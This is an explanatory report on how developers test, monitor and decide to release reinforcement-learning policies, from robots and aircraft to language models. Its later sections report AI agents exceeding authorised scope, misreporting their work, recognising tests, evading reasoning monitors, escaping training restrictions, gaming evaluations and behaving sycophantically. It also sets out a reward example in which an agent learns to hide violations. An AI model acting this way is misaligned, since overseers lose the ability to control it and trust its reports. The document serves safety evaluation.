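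A runtime monitor watches the policy in use and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, so that a simpler controller can take over. In *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, Zolfagharian (2024) argues that developers need such a monitor because tests can't anticipate every situation. The thesis's monitor, SMARLA, groups similar states by the policy's own estimates of return, as the STARLA search does, and predicts the probability of a safety violation. It can raise the alarm when that probability, or the lower or upper end of its confidence interval, passes a threshold. Using the upper end gives earlier alarms but more false ones.

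The warning systems that Kang and colleagues trained for BipedalWalker are monitors of this kind, and each classified at least 93% of examples correctly. But 70% of the examples came from successful episodes, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 70% of the time. The monitor trained on failures from random testing was right on 93.2% of CureFuzz's data and raised false alarms on only 0.24% of safe examples. If those data had the same mix, the monitor missed about 22% of failures, and these misses made up nearly all its errors.

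Most of the monitors had false-alarm rates below 1% per 25-step example, and the highest rate was 5.2%. A full 300-step episode contains 12 stretches of that length. If the stretches were independent, a monitor with a 0.24% rate would raise a false alarm in about 2.8% of safe episodes, and one with a 5.2% rate would do so in nearly half. The original policy fell in only 1.6% of episodes, so most alarms would be false even at the lower rate.

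A more serious limitation is that the 25 steps a monitor received before each fall last only about half a second in this simulator, so the monitor may have learned to recognise a fall already under way. Kang and colleagues did not measure how early an alarm would come. A team can check this by ending each example sooner, say 50 steps before the fall, and seeing how much accuracy drops. It then has to test whether the fallback can still prevent the fall from that point.

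The pass mark should apply to the whole system. Suppose the policy fails in 2% of flights, the monitor catches 80% of those failures in time, and the fallback saves 90% of the flights it takes over. The share of flights that still fail is

2% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.56%,

plus any in which a false alarm hands control to the fallback and the fallback crashes. The team should measure this combined rate on held-out tests, and measure it again after every repair, because the retrained policy may fail in ways that the monitor has never seen.

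A shield checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that would break a safety rule, so it can prevent a dangerous state before signs of failure appear. The rule can come from a barrier function, a tool from formal verification. The shield then allows only actions that keep the function above its limit, and the protection depends on how accurately the model used to build the function describes the real machine. A shield that intervenes often may also lead the policy into situations that were not in its training, unless the team trained the policy with the shield on.

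Abandoning the policy is easiest to justify when a conventional controller already does the job, because the team then gives up only the extra performance. The team should decide beforehand when it will stop, such as after a tenth failed attempt or once the total cost of testing exceeds a set sum, because after months of retraining, one more repair will probably seem worth trying. If the team divided its allowed error among ten attempts, an eleventh would also invalidate the guarantee.

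## How companies and safety standards organise the release decision

A company that already sells a machine has to show that a new policy improves on the controller its customers rely on. Boston Dynamics has described how it did this for a policy that helps the Spot robot walk. Miller and colleagues trained a different policy, which makes Spot run.

### Spot's route from simulation to customers

Spot's earlier walking controller used model predictive control, which predicts the results of possible movements before choosing one. The controller scored dozens of step patterns in less than a millisecond and used the best. Robots averaged hundreds of hours between falls. But when engineers changed the scoring rule to prevent a new kind of fall, they risked making the robot perform worse in other situations.

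The company therefore trained a policy for the part that was hard to program and kept the model-based controller for the rest. Training took over a million simulated runs, with random stairs, terrain and friction. The reward favoured following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. Any test result applies to the policy and the controller together, so a change to either can make the result out of date.

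The first gate is a set of simulated tests that get steadily harder. For example, engineers lower the friction to find the slipperiest floor the robot can cross reliably. The new policy has to do better than the current controller in chosen scenarios and no worse in hundreds of others where the current controller already does well.

Checking that a candidate holds the level in hundreds of scenarios is difficult because some scenarios will show a drop by chance. Suppose engineers test 300 scenarios and flag any where a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate shows a drop. They would flag about 15 even if nothing had changed. Engineers who rejected every candidate with a flag would block nearly all of them, but ignoring the flags could let a real loss through. Repeating the test on the flagged scenarios with new episodes would leave about one false alarm. Boston Dynamics doesn't describe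 its rule or how large a drop it tolerates.

If a policy passes, it moves to a fleet of test robots that run day and night, for a total of over 2,000 hours a week. The robots walk indoors and outdoors, on various stairs and floors, and in simulated weather, while engineers review their logs and a dashboard of performance figures.

The size of the fleet limits how much evidence it can produce each week. If the old controller fell once every 500 hours, the fleet would have about four falls a week. A week without falls would support only the claim that the new policy averages more than about 670 hours between falls. If the new policy halved the fall rate, the fleet would need about five weeks for an 80% chance of showing an improvement. Boston Dynamics releases a policy after "thousands of hours of simulated and on-robot runtime", a figure that doesn't separate hours on real robots from hours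 in simulation.

### Why it matters where engineers put each fall

When engineers can reproduce a fall in the simulator, they add it to either the training set or the evaluation set. As with the drone's recorded crashes, a fall used for training is no longer a fair test.

The edge of a container that holds spilled liquid is a difficult place for Spot because the floor there may be greasy. Suppose Spot falls six times at one such edge. If engineers use four of the falls for training and two for evaluation, the evaluation cases are nearly copies of the training cases. They would learn more by training on all the falls from one site and evaluating on all those from another. They should also decide how to split the falls before seeing which ones the new policy can handle. Otherwise, they could move the hard ones into training and make the evaluation easier.

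Falls that the simulator can't reproduce go into neither set. If they make up 30% of falls, retraining could remove every simulated failure and still leave the real robot falling 30% as often as before. Engineers would discover this only from the fleet. The share of falls they can't reproduce is therefore worth tracking as a measure of the simulator's quality.

Boston Dynamics writes that retraining effectively makes the policy robust to failures it has already seen. But several repairs in the Mario and BipedalWalker experiments caused new failures, which is a reason for caution. The company tests all software changes in simulation and on hardware before shipping them, so a retrained policy should go through both kinds of test again. It doesn't specify whether the count of fleet hours restarts at zero after retraining.

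The account also includes no numerical thresholds. The company says that the simulation results "met our standards" and that Spot is now less likely to fall, but it gives only a rough fall rate for the old controller and none for the new one. It doesn't report how many candidates failed. Other developers can copy the order of the steps but can't tell how strict the standards were.

### Separating the policy from the rest of the machine

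A machine can fail a test because of a part that wasn't trained with reinforcement learning. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy that steers an aircraft towards a target. The first flights went badly, and the team couldn't tell whether the policy had failed to transfer from simulation or the perception system had located the target poorly.

To separate the two explanations, the team replaced the real target with a virtual one, so that the policy no longer depended on perception. They flew six engagements with a stationary virtual target and eight with a moving one. The policy could intercept the virtual target and flew much as it had in simulation, which suggested that the policy was not the main problem. Besides perception, the data rate was another possible cause, because earlier flights had supplied data 10 to 20 times a second, while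 the policy had trained on data supplied 40 to 50 times a second.

The flights also exposed behaviour that training had never covered. In simulation, an engagement ended when the aircraft reached the target. The real aircraft flew through the virtual target and, in three of the six stationary engagements, turned aggressively to get it back in view. A release test should therefore continue past the point where a training episode ends. It should also record every input to the policy. In one case, the team suspected a bad estimate of the target's position but couldn't confirm it because it hadn't logged the estimate.

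The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, shows how a test team can fly policies it doesn't yet trust. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers at Lockheed Martin trained AI agents to evade simulated missiles. Participants told the magazine Aerospace America that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents. The best advanced from low- to medium- to high-fidelity simulation, and at least five flew on the aircraft.

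The crew took off manually and started each agent from a tablet. They took back control when the agent had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. To go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The participants judged the project by whether the training method carried over to real flight, not by how many missiles the agents evaded, because some scenarios were impossible. All agreed that the method had carried over, but they had worked on the project themselves and published no pass mark. They described no retraining after the flights.

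Results from this aircraft are also hard to credit to reinforcement learning alone. Shield AI, one of the companies in an earlier X-62A programme, reports using reinforcement learning "where appropriate" in *Autonomy for the World*.

During that earlier programme, according to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. It began with defensive manoeuvres and later moved on to nose-to-nose engagements with a crewed F-16. The team could change software this quickly because the aircraft had a safety pilot on board and a monitoring system that didn't depend on the agents. The Air Current reports that this system dates from the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits and remained unchanged when the aircraft received its machine-learning upgrade. Such protection can keep a test flight safe, but it doesn't show that the agent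 performs its task well enough for release.

Once a policy has been retrained on a test bench, good results on that bench are no longer independent evidence that it is ready for release. In *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop* (2023), engineers trained control policies for road-vehicle engines on a computer model and then moved them to a bench with real control hardware. They tried several weights for nitrogen oxide emissions in the reward, kept the best one and continued training on the bench. The best transferred policy took 72 hours of training, including 32 on the bench, compared with 189 hours for training entirely on the bench. Because the bench had become part of training, the engineers would need another test, such as driving a real car, before release.

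### The argument that links tests to a release

Justifying a release takes both test results and an explanation of why those tests, in those conditions, support the claim that the machine is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for building a safety case for a learned component.

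The method uses Goal Structuring Notation to draw the argument as a diagram. The top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements assigned to it in the stated environment. One branch below it deals with development and another with deployment. The diagram also records assumptions, such as that the requirements themselves are correct.

For the delivery drone, one branch might contain the claim that fewer than 0.1% of flights end in a collision. The evidence could be 2,995 held-out flights without a collision. The argument then needs a justification for assuming that those flights resemble real deliveries. If the drone starts delivering in a windier region, the claim loses its support even if the test results are correct. The argument shows that the claim depends on this assumption, which a spreadsheet of passed tests would not.

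AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that draws boxes around pedestrians. A requirement can state that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits the pedestrian, and testers can check each image separately. A single action of a policy usually has no known right answer. Slowing down near a tree may be right or wrong depending on what a drone does next, so the requirements have to cover whole sequences of actions.

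### AMLAS-RL and its delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning and called the result AMLAS-RL. Its six stages run alongside development, and each adds part of the safety case.

| Stage | What the team produces | In the vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the policy | Minimum success rate and limits on unsafe-zone time and collisions |
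| 2. Safety requirements | Versions that developers can implement and test | Unchanged, because the policy fully controls the vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal tests and independent verification | 500 training episodes at first, then 1,000 internal trials |
| 4. Model learning | A reward, a trained policy and internal test results | The policy passes |
| 5. Model verification | Results from an independent team | The policy falls short when it starts near the obstacle |
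| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system and a log of erroneous behaviour | Not reached |

The adaptation changed Stage 3 the most. A supervised network learns from a dataset that people can inspect in advance, whereas a policy produces its own data as it acts. AMLAS-RL therefore calls for plans instead of datasets and applies four tests of data quality to the simulator. The simulated inputs should match those of the real machine (relevance), and the physics should be correct (accuracy). The situations should cover the conditions of use (completeness), and training should return to important situations often enough (balance).

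Keeping the verification plan from the developers prevents them from training for the test, but this works only for the first round. When the policy fails from starting positions near the obstacle and the work goes back to Stage 3, the developers learn about those positions, so the next round needs some cases they haven't seen.

Development may also return to any earlier stage if no candidate passes the internal tests in Stage 4. If the policy fails in Stage 6, the team can search the log for the action that led to the fault and return to Stage 4. One possible response is to add a shield.

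The example shows how hard it can be to decide whether to send a policy back. The vehicle had to succeed in at least 60% of missions. The two teams' random trials together gave 906 successes in 1,500, or 60.4%, but the 95% lower bound on that rate is about 58%. If the true rate is 60.4%, the team would need about 40,000 trials for even a 50% chance of proving that it exceeds 60%. The failed test, with 57.6% success in 250 trials, is also inconclusive, because a vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would do that badly about a quarter of the time. The longer average time in unsafe zones, 23.48 steps compared with 15.51 in the verification team's random trials, is a more convincing reason to send the policy back, although Imrie and colleagues don't report how much that time varied between missions.

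In the developers' trials, 60.2% of missions reached the goal and 7.56% hit the obstacle, so the remaining 32% must have run out of energy. But successful missions had an average of 161 of their 250 energy units left, so they took only about 89 steps. This suggests that the vehicle often got stuck or wandered in the missions that ran out of energy, and that a slightly larger battery would not help much. Imrie and colleagues don't examine these missions.

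This safety case contains two errors. As printed, the first formula for the model checker requires the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions, and the second allows it to reach the goal in at most 10%. The two outcomes have evidently been swapped, since the reported results fit the intended requirements. The reported collision rate of 7.56% is also impossible in 1,000 trials, because it would mean 75.6 collisions. Neither error changes the main result, but a model checker checks whatever formula it is given, so a second person should compare each formula with its requirement.

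Imrie and colleagues don't say how to handle an overlap between Stages 3 and 4. The team plans its training data in Stage 3 but designs the reward in Stage 4, and the reward affects which situations the policy visits. In the example, the policy loses 10 points for hitting the obstacle. A policy that learns to stay well away from the obstacle will collect little experience near it, even if the simulator places objects at random. This could explain why the vehicle did badly when it started near the obstacle, though Imrie and colleagues didn't test this. Because of the overlap, a team can't finish Stage 3 before it has a reward, and it should recheck which situations the policy met in training after every change to the reward.

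The order of work also matters because anyone who writes a safety argument after the policy is finished will be tempted to choose requirements that the policy already meets. Such an argument can still expose gaps. Imrie and colleagues cite a safety case written afterwards, in which other researchers applied three AMLAS stages to an existing reinforcement learning component on the QCar, a small self-driving research vehicle.

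### What regulators and standards ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still extending its guidance to reinforcement learning. Its proposed rules on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning is to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. Comments closed on 12 August, and in September the agency still described the third issue as proposed.

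The agency has been clearer about retraining. It told the aviation trade publisher Halldale, for the article *Navigating the Runway*, that certified systems may not keep learning during operation under the current proposal. They have to learn offline, meaning away from live operation, so training in a simulator would be acceptable. A retrained policy would have to go through a controlled and documented change process, but the statement doesn't require a full reassessment after every update. Operators would also have to monitor the system in service.

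EASA's approach also leaves the pass mark to each application, and its paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities gives no failure rate or number of test episodes. The paper recommends asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they will detect falling performance after release (EASA, 2026). It says the amount of evidence should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* finds that current certification specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover machine learning.

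Road-vehicle developers can use ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, and UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Both mainly cover how developers build, justify and maintain their safety arguments, and neither sets a single failure rate that every learned policy must meet.

Developers have good reason to set their own acceptable failure rate, because a rate that suits a film recommender would be absurd for an aircraft. But a developer can then follow every step of a process and still set the rate too high. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving it from an existing system, existing safety standards or the views of experts and users. Boston Dynamics used its existing controller as the comparison. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes how developers assessed a simulated controller with a method adapted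 from the training of human controllers. Whichever source a team uses, the safety case should state the acceptable failure rate and explain why it is low enough.

A safety case also helps a team decide how much to repeat after retraining, because it links each claim to its evidence. For the drone, the result might look like this:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and requirements | Keep, if the drone's task and conditions are unchanged |
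| Comparison of the simulator with the real drone | Keep, but extend it if the new policy flies differently |
| Simulated tests and failure rates | Repeat |
| Proofs about the network | Repeat |
| Hours flown on real drones | Start again from zero |
| A monitor trained on the old policy's failures | Retest with the new policy |
| Fixed limits that override any policy | Keep, but check how often the new policy reaches them |

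A retrained policy needs a full reassessment of its behaviour, though the team can reuse much of its work on hazards and hardware. In ordinary software, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one function and retest only that. But retraining can change every weight in a network, and in the BipedalWalker experiment most of the failures left after each repair were new. A developer who wants to repeat only some of the behavioural tests should have to show why the earlier results from the other tests still apply.

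## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model that writes an answer makes a long series of small decisions, so developers can train it by reinforcement learning and test it as a policy. The state is the text so far: the developer's instructions, the user's message and whatever the model has already written. An action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The policy gives every possible token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product

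π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

When a model only writes text, the next state is easy to predict because it is the old text plus one token. But many models are now also agents, whose actions include tool calls such as running a program or opening a web page. The result of each call is added to the text, and nobody can predict it exactly. An episode can be a single answer or a coding task with hundreds of tool calls.

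OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses, according to the company's account quoted by Willison (2025). Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, graders score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Prompts, graders and recognised tests

Prompts can't be described by a fixed set of numbers with ranges, as a driving test in CARLA can with 66. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens, most of them gibberish, so developers sample prompts from past use. They can't simply reweight the old model's recorded answers to evaluate a new model, because every token is an action and the probability ratios multiply. If the average squared ratio between the new and old probabilities were only 1.01 per token, 1,000 tokens would divide the effective sample size by about 21,000.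 The new model therefore has to answer the old prompts afresh, and developers have to simulate the tools and users that respond to it.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. If a model passed 54,000 such tasks, the zero-failure bound would be about one failure in 18,000 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025. If each made one request a week, a failure rate just under that bound would mean about 28,000 failures a week. The bound also wouldn't apply to their requests, because coding tasks inside an AI company are a poor sample of what the public asks.

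The test oracle, or grader, is often another language model, because there is no formula for whether an answer is honest. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It flags 90 deceptive answers and 198 honest ones. If retraining halves the deception, the total number of flags falls from 288 to 244, a drop of only about 15%. Using the same grader for training and testing is worse, because the policy may have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

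A robot doesn't behave better because it has worked out that it is in a test, but a language model might. Let q be the share of test episodes that the model recognises as tests. The measured failure rate is then

q × (failure rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − q) × (failure rate when it doesn't).

Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. If the model never misbehaved in those samples, a measured failure rate of 1% would mean a rate of 1.7% in the rest. That error is tolerable, but if the model recognised 95% of tests, the true rate would be twenty times the measured one. The calculation may also underestimate the true rate, since a model can recognise a test without writing anything that reveals it. But recognising a test doesn't always change what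 a model does. Comparing recognised with unrecognised episodes helps show whether it does, though any difference could also arise because the recognised tests are more artificial.

### What OpenAI measures and what it judges

OpenAI decides whether to release a model using capability thresholds, alignment tests (checks that the model does what people intend and stays within its limits) and tests by outsiders. The thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

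A robot has to reach a pass mark before deployment, but a language model that scores higher on a test of hacking ability is more dangerous, so a high score brings stricter conditions. GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI still released it, but added safeguards and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. The dangerous testing error is therefore a score that is too low, which a model could cause by performing below its ability.

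| Check | What OpenAI can count | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Scores on tests of biology, hacking and AI research | Whether the scores amount to "High" or "Critical", and which safeguards are enough |
| Alignment tests | How often the model exceeds its authorised scope or misreports its work | How low each rate must be, and whether one improvement makes up for another loss |
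| Jailbreak regression tests | How many known ways round the safety training still work | How much loss of resistance to accept |
| Outside tests | Rates of attack or test awareness in the outsiders' scenarios | How much weight to give them |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the alignment tests, which check, for example, whether the model respects warnings, admits that a search tool is broken, and leaves a tempting shortcut alone when a hacking task is very difficult. In July, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. According to the system card, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

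The announcement doesn't give the number of runs behind the 0%, so we can't calculate a bound on the true rate. The test also reproduces a failure that OpenAI knew about while it was training the model to respect restrictions, so it is more like a regression test than a fresh one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got the opposite ranking from a different test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others install. Both results can be right, since a model can learn to avoid one kind of overreach and still commit another.

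### GPT-4o: a failure that passed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the positive results.

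The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Like a reward-based oracle for a robot, the trial in effect tested the model on what it had been trained to earn, which was users' approval. A sycophantic model does well on both the ratings and the trial, so the trial could hardly have caught the problem.

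OpenAI returned users to an earlier version, which is the easiest remedy when the old policy still works. It also changed its release criteria. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), a model's behaviour problems should get the same testing as any safety risk. OpenAI said it would let such problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. This change gives testers' impressions more weight, which seems right for failures that nobody can yet measure, but it also makes the standard harder for outsiders to check.

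### GPT-6.1 Astra: a failure that testing caught

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The news reports give no failure rates or numerical threshold.

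The model had improved in another way, giving up less often on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. An invented example shows how training could produce this trade-off. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and 0.3 for stopping to ask permission, and loses 2 points if a grader catches it exceeding its scope. If the grader catches a share d of violations, an agent that finishes by exceeding its scope earns 1 − 2d on average, which is more than it would earn by asking if d is below 35%. Leaving the violation out of its report lowers d, so the same reward can encourage the agent both to exceed its scope and to hide that it did. It is unknown whether anything like this happened to GPT-6.1 Astra.

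OpenAI's response was closer to policy repair than to starting again. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate the regression while it kept refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It isn't clear whether the company trained it from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to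 jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

Omitting an obstacle is uncomfortably close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have reduced the problem to an acceptable level, or it may have accepted more of it this time. Failure rates for both models on the same tests would show which. Comparing each release only with the last also permits gradual decline. thezvi goes further, arguing that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. That is reasonable, but it depends on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

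### Automated repair of ten failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that fix alignment failures. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and retrained small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. They worked on ten failures, one at a time: sycophancy, jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

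Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method and described it in writing before seeing any result. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

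A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives c = 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of c over three to five benchmarks, which discourages fixes that suit only one. For example, c values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of only 0.4, so a method with c = 0.5 on every benchmark does better. When the agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Similarly, some repairs of the BipedalWalker policy helped against only one testing method.

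The top method for every failure also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so for an independent check they relied on Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations over several turns. The chosen methods reduced the target behaviour on Petri in almost every case and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

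Their check for side effects was less demanding. The evaluator rejected a method if the model became significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. But a small test can miss a real loss. With 200 questions, a fall from 70% to 64% would pass, because the 95% interval around the new score would still include 70%. The check also didn't cover other abilities, which could have suffered. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one alignment failure can worsen another. They didn't test whether the fixes would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters because many of the fixes trained the model on its own selected answers or on pairs of better and worse ones.

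Comparing the agents with people is harder. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method outperformed the researchers' ideas on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. However, the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would look about 5 points better than it was. An error of that size can't explain the 65-point difference, but the agents' chance to iterate might explain much of it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

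Some agents exploited the same noise. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a banned plan. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. The count includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and the reviewer that confirmed these cases ran on the same model as the agents.

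In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning attempt used only about 2,400 examples. The audit was an independent check for the small models, but not here, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the Petri score.

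All of this depends on having a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures that others already knew how to measure. There was no release test for GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, so such an agent would have had no benchmark score to optimise.

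### Moving the gate into training

A language-model agent may have real tools during training, so unlike a simulated drone, it can do damage long before the release gate. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take about 900 actions in that time.

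The same month, OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before continuing a frontier training run, meaning one for its most capable models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied them to development decisions such as training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison of companies' policies, found that they already provided for evaluations during training and set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's proposal changes the default, because the run stays stopped until someone has made the case for continuing.

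A safety case for a policy still in training is harder to make than one for release. The policy changes with every update, so tests on today's version don't show how next week's will behave. Developers could repeat the alignment tests at intervals, but between tests the argument has to rest mainly on containment, meaning that even if the policy misbehaves, it can't reach anything important and someone will stop it in time. The case would also need to limit how far training may go before the next review.

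OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after the September incident. Before resuming on 1 October, it blocked the models' internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. These tests searched for failures, so they don't show how many flaws remain, and they targeted the restricted environments instead of the policy. In a separate pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

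Blocking internet access during training protects outsiders, but it makes training less like actual use. A model trained without internet access may first use live websites during its release tests, or after them.
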